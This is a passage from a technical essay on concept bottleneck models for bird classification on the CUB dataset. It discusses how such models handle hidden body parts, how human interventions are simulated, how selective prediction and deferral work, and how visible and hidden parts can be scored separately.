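The second term is the chance that none of the five clues appears. It is correct only if the clues occur independently, which is doubtful for birds because a black crown and a black nape tend to occur together. Whatever the exact bound, a predictor trained on a dataset with closely related concepts can be right about the belly in most photographs without using any of the belly's pixels.

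They nevertheless reject the view that ignoring the location is a benefit. They argue that the scores then stop explaining the prediction, and that changes elsewhere in the picture can alter them. For example, a model might list "black crown" and "yellow belly" as its reasons for choosing a species. A reader would count two pieces of evidence, but there is only one if both scores came from the head.

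The harm is greatest for a user who inspects the part. Suppose a female warbler's grey belly is in full view, and the model infers a "yellow belly" score of 0.9 from her head. The user sees the grey belly and correctly changes the score to 0. But during training the label predictor received a high "yellow belly" score whenever a warbler's head was present, so the 0 counts as evidence that the head is missing and lowers the probability of the correct species.

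Saralajew and colleagues described this mechanism but did not measure its effect on corrections. The mechanism arises from the same labels that lead the model to make confident predictions about hidden bellies, but it can also occur when the belly is visible.

A user who reads the scores as a description of the photograph needs to know which scores are inferred, and a single number per concept cannot show that.

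### What should a person enter for a part that nobody can see?

Koh and colleagues simulated interventions on CUB by using the stored class-level labels in place of a person's answers. Each intervention replaces a whole group of related concepts at once, such as all those for belly colour. In the independent model, the label predictor accepts the 1s and 0s directly. In the sequential and joint models it takes log-odds, so a 1 becomes the 95th percentile of that concept's log-odds in the training data and a 0 becomes the 5th.

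The paper gives two different rules for correcting hidden parts. According to the main text, the researchers replaced a predicted value only if the concept was visible in the picture, which would leave the prediction for a hidden belly unchanged. According to the appendix, they set the corrected value of every hidden concept to 0, whatever the class-level label. The paper reports one set of intervention results and doesn't reconcile the two rules.

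The difference matters because a 0 marks a concept as absent. Under the appendix rule, a person asked about a hidden belly would enter 0 for all six belly colours that remain in the prepared dataset. In the class-level labels used to train the label predictor, species have this pattern if their belly is some other colour, such as red, or if no colour has a majority. The zeros entered for a hidden belly would therefore count as evidence for a scarlet tanager.

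Both rules are meant to avoid an unrealistic correction, in which the simulated person takes the colour of a hidden belly from the species label. Koh and colleagues caution that their results are still optimistic, because the simulated person never makes mistakes and all birds of a species are given the same concept values. For the female warbler with the grey belly, the simulation would enter "yellow", although a real user would see grey.

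A small example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. A linear label predictor has to choose between a warbler, a sparrow and a vireo. The belly is out of sight, and the concept predictor gives "yellow belly" a score *c* of 0.5. After adding up the evidence from the visible concepts, the class scores are

$$\text{warbler} = -4 + 7c, \qquad \text{sparrow} = 0.5 - 3c, \qquad \text{vireo} = 0$$

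The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total.

| What happens to "yellow belly" | Warbler | Sparrow | Vireo | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the score at 0.5 | 31% | 19% | 51% | Vireo |
| Enter 0 | 1% | 62% | 37% | Sparrow |
| Enter 1 | 95% | 0% | 5% | Warbler |
| Average the results for 0 and 1 | 48% | 31% | 21% | Warbler |

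Each of the three ways of handling the hidden belly leads to a different species. Entering 0 nearly rules out the warbler, even though nobody has seen the belly. Leaving the score at 0.5 treats the belly as halfway between yellow and not yellow. That fits neither the warbler nor the sparrow, so the vireo scores highest, although one of the others would beat it whichever colour the belly turned out to be.

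Averaging calculates the result for each possible belly colour and weights it by the probability of that colour. If 0.5 is a sound estimate of the chance of a yellow belly in this photograph, and the label predictor is right about visible bellies, the average gives the correct probability of each species. The average changes with the estimate, so a 20 per cent chance of a yellow belly would give about 50 per cent for the sparrow and 20 per cent for the warbler.

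In practice, the estimate is the weak point because it comes from the same concept predictor. If the training data stored hidden bellies as 0, the score for a bird seen from behind will be near 0, so leaving the score alone, averaging with it and entering 0 will all have much the same result. If the model learned from class-level labels, the score already reflects the species, so leaving a score of 0.95 in place does little harm to the species prediction, while entering 0 overrides a reasonable inference.

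Averaging also takes more computation when a question has several possible answers, because the program has to go through every possible belly colour. With two hidden parts, it has to go through all the combinations or a random sample of them. People can supply the probabilities themselves, as the participants in CUB-S did, but they need a way to give graded answers.

### A third answer: "cannot tell"

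A model could decline to give an answer about the belly. Researchers call this selective prediction, or classification with a reject option. In the notation of *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026), a predictor *f* comes with a selection function *s*, which is 1 when the system gives its answer and 0 when it abstains. Two numbers describe the result:

$$\text{coverage} = P[s(X)=1], \qquad \text{risk} = E[\ell(f(X),Y) \mid s(X)=1]$$

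Coverage is the share of cases that get an answer. Risk is the average loss *ℓ* on those cases, which is the error rate if each mistake counts as 1. A system that answers for 600 of 1,000 bellies and is wrong about 30 of them has a coverage of 60 per cent and a risk of 5 per cent. Abstaining more often usually lowers both.

Chow's rule, the classic method for deciding when to abstain, permits an answer only when the system is confident enough. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for "cannot tell", the system should abstain for every score between 0.2 and 0.8. At a "yellow belly" score of 0.7, for example, answering "present" has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, so its expected penalty is 0.3, which is higher than the penalty for abstaining. *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025) describes newer alternatives, such as training a selector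 together with the network, or rejecting inputs whose predicted label kept changing during training.

A threshold on the concept score will often fail for hidden parts, because the score may be close to 0 or 1 even when the picture doesn't show the part. For a hidden belly, a score of 0.95 learned from class-level labels and a score of 0.02 learned from stored zeros would lead to firm but opposite answers.

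The probabilistic CBM in Raman and colleagues' comparison is designed to estimate its own uncertainty, which might make it better able to flag a covered part. Its CUB scores hardly changed when a patch covered the part, but those scores would not show a rise in uncertainty, so they don't settle whether it could have flagged the part.

A more direct approach is to train the decision to abstain on labels for ambiguity. *CHASE* (2026) does this for a different task, in which a model decides from a sequence of measurements whether something is connected, not connected or too ambiguous to call. It uses simulated data, where the ambiguous sequences are known, to train the part of the model that accepts or rejects an answer, so that part learns from more than whether the model's guess was wrong.

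CUB has the labels needed for such training. Every answer has a certainty code, so a developer could add an output for each question that predicts whether a worker would choose "not visible". The keypoint flags could serve as a second source of visibility labels. Even when a photograph taken from behind hides the belly's colour, the question of whether the belly is visible has a correct answer, "no". The model's outputs could then indicate that the belly is not visible and, separately, that it is probably yellow given the rest of the bird.

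Another option is to hand the question to a person. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies "learning to defer" to CBMs, so that the system learns when to use its own prediction and when to use a human expert's. The paper stresses that experts can be wrong, so always deferring may not be the best policy. Deferral would help with a bird's belly in deep shade, which an expert may read better than the network. It adds less when the belly is behind a branch, because the expert sees the same photograph and can contribute only general knowledge of birds. A form that requires the expert to choose "yellow" or "not yellow" would record that knowledge, or a guess, as if it were an observation.

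The label predictor also has to handle the third answer, "cannot tell". If the software converts that answer to 0 before predicting the species, the user sees the abstention but it doesn't affect the prediction. The software can instead average over the possible answers or use an input that marks the concept as unknown.

### Scoring visible and hidden parts separately

A single accuracy figure for a concept can favour the model that is worse at describing what is in view. Suppose the belly is visible in 600 of 1,000 test photographs and hidden in the other 400, and half the birds in each group belong to yellow-bellied species. One model predicts "absent" unless it detects yellow feathers on the belly. The other infers the colour from the species. The table compares predictions for visible bellies with what a careful observer sees, and predictions for hidden bellies with the usual colour for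 the species.

| Model | Visible bellies correct | Hidden bellies correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks at the belly | 95% | 50% | 77% |
| Infers from the species | 85% | 90% | 87% |

The second model is ten points ahead on the overall figure. The first would be better for a user who wants to compare the scores with the photograph, but only the separate figures show this.

The labels for the hidden group need as much care as the split. CUB's image-level labels are 0 for nearly every hidden concept, so a model that always predicts "absent" there would appear almost perfect. With class-level labels, a model instead scores well by guessing the species. If the concept refers to the picture and the model has a third answer, "cannot tell", that answer should count as correct for hidden parts.

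Coverage and risk are also more informative when reported separately for visible and hidden parts. Two models might each abstain on 400 of the 1,000 photographs, one on the hidden bellies and the other mostly on visible bellies in poor light. Their coverage would be identical, but the second would still give firm answers about most of the hidden bellies.

Published CUB results rarely allow such a comparison. Saralajew and colleagues come closest, because they scored each model against both the class-level labels and the workers' answers. A concept embedding model trained on class-level labels matched 94.9 per cent of those labels but only 81.2 per cent of the workers' answers. The second figure is close to the rate at which the two sets of labels agree with each other, as one would expect of a model that mostly reproduces each species' typical concepts.

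When the same kind of model learned from the workers' answers instead, it matched 79.8 per cent of those answers and 84.1 per cent of the class-level labels, which it had never been trained on. Saralajew and colleagues take this as support for image-level training, since the model recovers the species' concepts even from noisy labels. But the network may also be averaging over similar photographs and so predicting what workers usually marked for the species, including concepts that a particular picture hides. Scoring the entries with code 1 separately from the rest would help to distinguish the two explanations, and the dataset already contains the codes.
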